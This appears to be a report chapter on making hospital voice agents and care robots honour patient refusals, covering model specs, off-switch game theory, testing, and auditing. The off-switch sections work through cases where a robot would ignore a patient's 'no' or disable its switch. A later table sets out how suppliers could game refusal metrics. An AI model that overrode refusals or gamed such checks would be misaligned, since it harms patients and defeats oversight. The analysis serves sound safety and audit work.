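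The 2025 edition justifies trusting developers this much on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This is plausible for recipe apps, but a patient whose only local hospital uses Ana can't switch to a competitor.

Other rules in the 2025 edition do favor the patient. The model may not pursue revenue or its own continued operation as a goal. When it works independently on a longer task, it must have a time limit, and any software it delegates to must respect an order to stop. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. These rules restrict the goals that OpenAI gives the model, whereas a hospital's wish for a high containment rate would reach the model as a developer's instruction.

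Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which lets companies that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' interests. Whatever those companies instruct, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. If a patient asks a Claude-based agent for a nurse and it can't reach one, it should therefore at least tell her so, which would spare her a pointless wait but wouldn't get her a nurse.

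Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI repeated this in October, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has had since March for measuring the gap between described and actual behavior. A hospital shouldn't rely on either document to protect its patients. It should write its own rule that no other instruction may delay a transfer a patient has asked for, and make the supplier include that rule in both the contract and the model's instructions.

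### The off-switch game

Researchers have also asked whether a machine's own objective could give it a reason to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents a mathematical model with one human and one robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

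Suppose a robot about to wash a resident estimates an 80% chance that she would welcome the wash, worth 2 to her, and a 20% chance that she would hate it, worth −5.

- If it washes her regardless, the expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets her decide, she allows the wash when she would welcome it and stops it when she wouldn't, so the expected value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

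The robot does best to let the patient decide, because she knows the action's value to her, U, and the robot is uncertain of it. The expected value is E[max(U, 0)] if the robot defers to her and max(E[U], 0) if it relies on its own judgment. The first is never smaller than the second, provided that she always decides correctly. The difference, 1.0 in this example, is what the robot gains by letting her stop it. If the robot were certain of U, the difference would be zero.

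The result is weaker when people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. Suppose the resident makes the wrong choice with probability e, either stopping a wash she would have welcomed or allowing one she will hate. The value of letting her decide falls to 1.6 − 2.6e, which is below 0.6 once e exceeds about 38%. A robot that treats people with dementia as usually confused would therefore keep washing them, on the assumption that this is for their own good.

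Experience can have the same effect. After a year of successful washes, the robot may be 99% sure that she welcomes them. Washing her regardless is then worth 1.93 and letting her decide is worth 1.98 − 2.03e, so the robot should ignore her "no" if it thinks she is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

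The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. If Ana's training rewarded containment, that assumption doesn't hold. Ana could be very unsure what the patient wants and still gain by keeping her on the line.

It also matters who can tell the system to stop. In work on AI safety, this is usually whoever is in charge of the system, which in a hospital would be the operator. But a robot could then obey every command from the control room while ignoring the woman it is washing. The patient should be able to stop the robot herself. The operator may also stop it when she hasn't asked, but shouldn't be able to make it continue after she has said no.

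A deeper problem is that the game treats a refusal as evidence. The robot stops because her "no" suggests the wash would be bad for her, so strong enough evidence that it would be good for her could outweigh her refusal. But a patient with capacity is entitled to refuse even when she is wrong about what is good for her. The machine's uncertainty is a useful extra reason to stop, but her right to refuse shouldn't depend on it.

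### Combining a learned rule with a fixed stop

A fixed stop works well for clear refusals, but a learned rule is better suited to remarks like "My daughter usually does this with me", which a phrase list is unlikely to contain. Most systems should have both, and how the developer connects them matters a great deal.

Suppose the fixed stop catches 60% of all refusals, the learned rule catches 80%, and their failures are independent. If either can stop Ana alone, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%. If both must agree, they catch only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, which is less than either catches alone. Letting either one stop the call also leads to more false withdrawals. If the two wrongly stop 2% and 5% of other calls, together they wrongly stop about 7%.

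Some systems withdraw only when a learned rule and a fixed mechanism agree. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent in which the model and other signals can propose a handoff, but a fixed policy outside the model determines whether it is appropriate. A single request or keyword isn't enough. The system counts requests for a human and restarts the count when the subject changes, so a patient who asked for a nurse while discussing her medicines, and again while discussing parking, could be counted as having asked only once. This may prevent needless transfers in a shop. For patients, the learned rule should be able to stop the system when the fixed mechanism doesn't, but never to cancel a stop that the fixed mechanism has triggered.

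Slurred speech can make the phrase list and the model fail at the same time, so their failures won't be independent. The true figure would be below 92%, and some patients would still need a key or button.

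## Testing and auditing withdrawal

A developer can estimate how many refusals a voice agent or robot will miss, but somebody has to test it to find out. Hospitals need tests before release, with people or software playing the patients, and audits of real conversations for as long as the system is in use. Conditions on a ward at night are very different from those in a supplier's laboratory, and Yu argues that a safeguard should be judged by whether it works in the conditions where it has to protect the patient.

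### A test plan

| What to vary | What to include |
|---|---|
| Wording | Clear, indirect and ambiguous refusals, and wordless ones such as pressing the key, hanging up or pushing the robot away |
| Language | Every language the system offers, and callers who switch language halfway |
| Speech | Typical, accented, quiet, mildly slurred and severely slurred |
| Emotion | Calm, cheerful, frightened and angry |
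| Point in the task | The greeting, while the machine is talking, between questions, at the last question, and after an earlier refusal |

Testing every combination of 12 refusals, four languages, five kinds of speech, four emotions and five points in the call would take 4,800 tests. A tester can start with far fewer by covering every pair of values, such as slurred speech and the last question, at least once. That takes at least 60 tests, because each of the 12 refusals must be tested with each of the five kinds of speech.

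These 60 or so tests are good for finding failures, but they give a poor estimate of how often the system will fail, because one test caller in five has severely slurred speech and few hospitals have that proportion among their patients. To estimate the failure rate, the hospital needs a second set of tests, drawn at random in roughly the proportions it expects among its own patients.

As in training, each test case with a refusal needs a matching case without one. Otherwise, a system that stops at every remark would get a perfect score. The hospital should write these cases itself and keep them from the supplier, because a model trained on them may pass without being able to handle other cases.

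Some patients prefer the machine, so the tests should include them. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes simulated callers who turn down a transfer and ask the agent to handle the problem itself. Callers who accept a transfer hang up as soon as the agent says it is connecting them, so a pass doesn't prove that anybody answered. A hospital's test should continue until a nurse has accepted the call and record how long that took.

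With a robot, the tester refuses at each stage of the task by speaking, pushing its arm away and going limp. The tester scores the robot on how long it takes to reach a safe state and whether it stays there.

### How far to trust simulated patients

Testers can use simulated patients to run thousands of these tests overnight. For *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (2026), Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues built simulated patients with different levels of health literacy, who could be cooperative, distracted or adversarial. They ran 500 conversations between these patients and an AI that helps people choose an antidepressant. The AI's first guess at the medical concept a patient meant was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy, a gap that an overall average would have hidden.

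But simulated patients are easier to deal with than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 shopping and airline tasks. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. People were polite in about 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. The customer service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

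Short messages are the biggest worry for testing refusals, because patients on the phone mostly answer in a word or two. Newer models may not fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When they told one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

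Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in health care. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and had most of them consult a chatbot. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Language models playing the participants did so in 60.7%, and their scores on this task were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. A tester who relied on the simulation would have looked for problems in the wrong scenarios, though the chatbots dated from 2024.

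Simulation also works worst for the patients testers most need to learn about. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated shoppers were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* reports that models were worst at imitating groups whose members' responses varied.

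A supplier may use the same model to play the patient and to run the agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users gave kinder feedback to one chosen agent. This bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, yet none of three published sets of checks for simulators detected it. The simulated patient's opinion therefore shouldn't decide whether a test passed.

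A failure with a simulated patient is worth fixing, because a system that argues with a polite and fluent caller will probably argue with a curt one. Passing a simulated test proves much less. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A hospital might run 5,000 simulated refusals, fix the failures, and then pay volunteers with varied speech to act out 300 more.

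Mukherjee and colleagues report similar testing at Hippocratic AI, where more than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 test calls to the company's agents. Clinicians can recognize a dangerous mistake, but a healthy nurse who knows how voice agents work isn't much like a frightened man struggling to find his words.

### What a clean result proves

Even if the system honors all 300 of the volunteers' refusals, it might still miss some in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent tests without a miss. So the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. At 120 refusals a day, that could still mean about one missed refusal a day.

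The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something never happens in n tests, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within subgroups. If 30 of the 300 volunteers had slurred speech, a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate for people like them is probably below 10%.

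A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the overall miss rate to about 1.6%. To claim a limit of 1% despite one miss, the hospital would need about 475 tests. The hospital has to choose the number of tests before it starts, because a tester who can keep going until 300 in a row are clean will eventually pass almost any system. Repeating the same 300 tests after fixing the failure doesn't count, because the developer now knows the questions.

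The tests also have to be independent. If the hospital repeats ten wordings 30 times each, and the system always treats a given wording the same way, the hospital has effectively run only ten tests. With no failures in ten tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

Language models don't always respond to the same wording in the same way, though. In an experiment reported in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers gave models the same prompts 5 times and then 150 times. Of the 4,923 prompts that the model Qwen handled safely in all five tries, 790 (16%) produced at least one unsafe reply in the longer run. Qwen's overall rate of unsafe replies hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. So testing many different refusals once each gives a good estimate of how often a system misses a refusal overall, but a hospital that wants to be sure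 about "Get me a nurse" has to test that phrase hundreds of times.

The hospital should measure false withdrawals the same way. If the system wrongly stops in 15 of 300 matched conversations without a refusal, its false withdrawal rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The hospital should rerun both sets of conversations after every software update, because the old results may not apply to the updated system.

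### Auditing real conversations

After release, conversations are unscripted, so reviewers don't know in advance which ones contain a refusal. Suppose a system handles 10,000 conversations in a week and flags 400 as refusals. Reviewers check all 400 and agree with 360. They then check a random sample of 480 of the 9,600 unflagged conversations and find five refusals that the system missed. That rate, about 1.04%, implies about 100 missed refusals among the 9,600.

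| | Patient refused | Patient didn't refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Not flagged | About 100 | About 9,500 | 9,600 |

The supplier can truthfully advertise that 90% of its system's flags are right. But patients refused in about 460 conversations, and the system caught 360 of them, or about 78%.

Reading more of the flagged conversations would never reveal the cases the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no method can put a useful limit on the missed cases by looking only at those a filter selected, so the auditor has to sample what the filter left out. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), auditors of social media face the same problem with harmful posts. They can easily check the posts a platform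 flagged, but they need large samples to estimate how many harmful posts it missed, because missed posts are rare.

The estimate of 78% is rough because it depends on only five refusals found in the sample. Finding three or eight would have been unsurprising. The usual 95% interval for five refusals in a sample of 480 is about 0.34% to 2.4%, which means between 33 and 230 missed refusals, so the system may have caught anywhere from 61% to 92% of refusals. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) also warns that such estimates can be seriously biased when the cases are rare and the sample is small.

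If reviewers listened to four times as many conversations and found 20 refusals in 1,920, the share caught would still be 78%, but the interval would narrow to between 70% and 86%. At three minutes per conversation, this would take 96 hours instead of 24.

An auditor can listen to fewer calls by sampling more heavily where refusals are likely. Suppose 1,200 of the unflagged calls ended early or contained long silences, and 80 of the 100 missed refusals are among them. By listening to about 200 of those calls and 280 of the rest, and weighting the results by group size, the auditor can estimate the number of missed refusals about as precisely as with 900 calls chosen at random. The auditor still needs to sample the other 8,400 calls, because the software is likely to have missed polite refusals in ordinary calls.

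Showing that very few refusals were missed takes much more work. If reviewers check about 300 of the 9,600 conversations and find no missed refusals, they can rule out 96 or more in the full set. Ruling out ten or more requires checking about 2,500 conversations and, again, finding none.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of the refusals in the calls they review, the five they found represent about six actual refusals, the estimated number missed rises to about 125, and the estimated share caught falls to 74%. Reviewers should listen to the audio where permitted rather than only read transcripts, and two people should independently judge some of the calls.

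Software can score every call, but it may miss the same refusals as the system it is checking, so it is better for choosing which calls people hear than for producing the final count. Suppliers can also have people check calls at random. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how reviewers rechecked a random 2.5% of live calls to see whether the AI had filled in forms correctly, and reviewers could listen for refusals in the same way.

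### The measures, and how to game them

| Measure | How to game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed refusals, as a share of all refusals | Count only requests that use set phrases | Sample unflagged conversations |
| False withdrawals, as a share of conversations without a refusal | Ask "Are you sure?" until patients give in, then record that they never refused | Listen to calls that continued after a possible refusal |
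| Time to a person | Start the clock late, leave out callers who hang up, or have a receptionist answer and pass the call on | Time from the first request until someone who can help accepts the patient |
| Repeated requests: the share of refusing patients who have to ask more than once | End the call after the first request, or restart the count when the subject changes | Link all of a patient's calls from the same day |
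| Standing refusals ignored | Let them expire, or record them where the phone system can't read them | Compare the call list with every refusal on record |
| Care after refusal | Leave out patients who gave up on getting care | Follow everyone who refused, whatever happened next |

The hospital can count exactly how many standing refusals were ignored. A simple program can compare each night's call list with the coded refusals, and any match is a failure. Most of the other measures depend on sampling or judgment.

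A supplier can game nearly all of these measures most effectively by making refusal hard to express. Suppose 120 patients a day ask Ana for a person, and Ana honors 90 of the requests, or 75%. The supplier then stops Ana from mentioning that a person is available. After the change, 60 patients a day ask, most of them bluntly, and Ana honors 54 of the requests, or 90%. The miss rate falls from 25% to 10%, but 36 fewer patients a day reach a person.

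An auditor should report how many patients per 1,000 refuse, and investigate a sudden fall as seriously as a rise. A person should also phone a random sample of patients, including some who hung up, and ask whether they wanted a human at any point. Automatic records can't replace these calls. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged a third of the conversations that had passed automatic scoring to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

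Audits should count hang-ups as a separate category. *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots*, a study of a phone robot at a vaccination clinic, found that about 12% of calls ended as soon as they connected. Some were probably nuisance calls, but some callers may have hung up because they realized they were talking to a robot. A supplier that leaves these calls out may miss the most common way patients refuse.

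The average time to reach a person can hide the longest waits. If nine patients wait one minute and the tenth waits 41, the average is five minutes. It is better to report the median, the time within which 90% of patients reached someone, and the share who gave up. Hospitals have their own reason to keep these waits short. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that in the Alibaba experiment, taking over from the AI made chats 40.8% longer when the customer was already upset, compared with 19.1% longer when the problem was technical.

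Every measure needs a breakdown by age, language, disability and type of speech. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, an AI agent completed 45.2% of shopping tasks for American participants overall, 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% for speakers of the latter who were 55 or older. An AI system could easily miss refusals more often in some groups too. But if people with slurred speech make up 5% of patients, a random sample of 480 unflagged conversations includes only about 24 with them. Even if the auditor finds no missed refusals in those 24, the true rate for that group could be nearly 12%. The auditor has to sample small groups more heavily or combine samples from several months.

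### Looking for second-class care

A hospital may honor every refusal promptly and still give worse care to the patients who refuse. They might get later appointments, shorter explanations or fewer reminders. To detect this, the hospital has to compare their subsequent care with that of patients who accepted the machine.

Suppose 3% of the patients who accepted Ana arrive for a procedure without having fasted, compared with 12 of the 200 who refused, or 6%. If refusing made no difference, a rate at least that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the hospital should investigate. If only 50 patients had refused and three hadn't fasted, the rate would also be 6%, but a rate at least that high would occur by chance nearly 20% of the time.

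Even a clear difference may have another cause. Patients who refuse may be older, sicker or less fluent in the clinic's language, and might have arrived unprepared anyway. The hospital should compare similar patients, such as 70-year-olds having the same procedure with the same interpreter needs. It can also check how such patients fared before it introduced Ana. If those who refuse now arrive unprepared more often than similar patients did then, perhaps because the nurses who used to phone them have gone, their care has got worse even though nobody treats them unkindly.

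For robots, the outcomes to compare might be falls, pressure sores, missed washes and the time a resident waits to get out of bed. Auditors should look for worse outcomes among patients who accept the robot as well as among those who refuse it. If those who accept it do worse, staff need to tell the next patient before she chooses.

### Who should do the auditing

Hospital staff should run the routine checks, because they know what a refusal looks like on their own wards and can fix a problem the same day. But a manager who bought the system to save money has a reason not to find missed refusals, and a nurse may not want to report her own ward, so someone else should repeat some of the checks.

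Patients can help decide what the audit should count. Stanford Health Care has a Patient Partner Panel that helps assess the ethics of its AI tools. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that the program recruited 14 patients. It quotes law professor Michelle Mello, who helped develop the program, as saying that they give useful advice without delaying the assessments. According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, members are trained in how AI works and paid for their time. Before a meeting, they receive a plain-English description of the tool, and four of them then discuss it on a video call with a moderator. The whole panel can suggest changes to the draft report.

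A panel like this could judge borderline cases, such as whether "I suppose so" was a refusal, and help set the threshold for stopping. But its members volunteered to learn about AI, so a hospital should also recruit a few patients who have refused it.

Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad results if the supplier can't choose them or stop them from publishing. They need access to the unflagged conversations, which a supplier may be reluctant to give. They should also fix the sampling plan before they see any results, because all of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees depend on this.

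The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, already tests private insurers by phoning them in foreign languages. An interpreter must be available within eight minutes of the caller reaching a representative, according to a court ruling published by FindLaw, so the wait to reach the representative doesn't count. *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring* (Chavez-Valdez, 2021), a memo to insurers, describes in advance what the agency would monitor. The same agency, or a state prosecutor enforcing California's new 15-minute rule, could have test callers say "I want a person" and time the response.

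Test callers have to follow their script carefully, as one disputed call shows. According to Healthcare Dive, a tester phoned UnitedHealth in French but never asked the required opening question, so the employee never gave the required answer. The agency cut several plans' ratings from five stars to four, and a Texas judge later sided mostly with the insurer. A hospital shouldn't let much depend on one call either. If one call in 20 fails, the measured failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

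Test calls also occupy nurses whom real patients need. Testers should let the nurse go as soon as she has accepted the call, and avoid the busiest hours except for a few calls meant to test service at those times. The supplier shouldn't know which numbers the testers use.

### Logs about people who refused to be recorded

An audit works best with recordings, but some patients refuse because they don't want to be recorded. If a hospital keeps the audio of a woman saying "Stop recording me" to prove that it stopped, it has ignored part of her request.

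For these patients, the hospital should keep a short record of the event without their words. It might contain the date, the machine, whether the patient spoke or pressed a key, when the machine stopped, when a person took over and whether the patient got the care. The hospital can use this record to measure waiting times and care after refusal, but it needs other methods, such as test callers, volunteers and follow-up calls by a person, to find refusals that the system missed.

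An auditor who samples unflagged recordings will sometimes hear a patient refuse to be recorded while the system keeps recording. The auditor should note the failure, tell the hospital so that a person can apologize to the patient, and have the recording deleted once a second reviewer has confirmed the failure. US privacy law generally lets hospitals use patient records to check the quality of care without asking each patient, but a patient who objected to the recording would reasonably want it deleted.

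The vaccination clinic's system couldn't record calls after a transfer to staff, and *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots* treats this as a gap to fill. For a patient who has just refused software, the lack of a recording is closer to a protection, and the hospital can still ask her how the conversation with staff went.

A log of refusals can also harm patients if it spreads. Staff might start to see the patients listed in it as difficult, and the supplier might use it to train a more persuasive agent. The hospital should let only the auditors see the log, forbid the supplier to train on it, and delete individual entries after a fixed period, perhaps a year. It should also merge very small groups in published tables, because on a ward with one Bengali speaker, "one Bengali-speaking patient refused the washing robot" identifies him. Each patient's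 standing refusal stays in their medical record, where staff need it.

### What an audit should publish

A useful published audit would contain at least the following:

- the system's name and software version, the dates, and the tasks it performed
- the number of conversations or robot sessions, flagged refusals, hang-ups and standing refusals
- how the auditors chose their sample, how many unflagged cases they checked and how many refusals they found
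- every measure with its uncertainty, broken down by patient group, including groups too small for a firm conclusion
- the threshold for stopping and who chose it
- who did the audit, who paid for it, and what the hospital changed afterwards

The raw counts matter more than the percentages because readers can better judge how much to trust "78% of refusals caught" if they know it depends on five missed cases in 480.

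No hospital or supplier appears to have published an audit of this kind for patients who refuse AI or robots, though some may have done one privately. Their published results mostly cover other things. The Florida neurology practice that uses AI to answer its phones reported that its backlog fell from more than 500 messages to fewer than ten and that it resolved over 90% of requests the same day, according to Espinosa and colleagues. Patients benefit from these improvements, but the figures would be the same if the AI ignored every tenth request for a person.

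*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews consistently find a lack of checks on patient chatbots after release. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of AI support for people who have experienced sexual violence, found that many of its sources called for handing users to a human. None made this testable with defined triggers, time limits and a plan for failure. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using recordings and transcripts to check whether patient-facing systems escalate when they should, which would cover part of the testing needed.

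Missed requests appear in published studies more or less by accident. *Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* mentions a participant who asked the chatbot for a human agent and didn't get one. The paper lists this under "unanswerable questions", along with a question about clinics in Sepang District.
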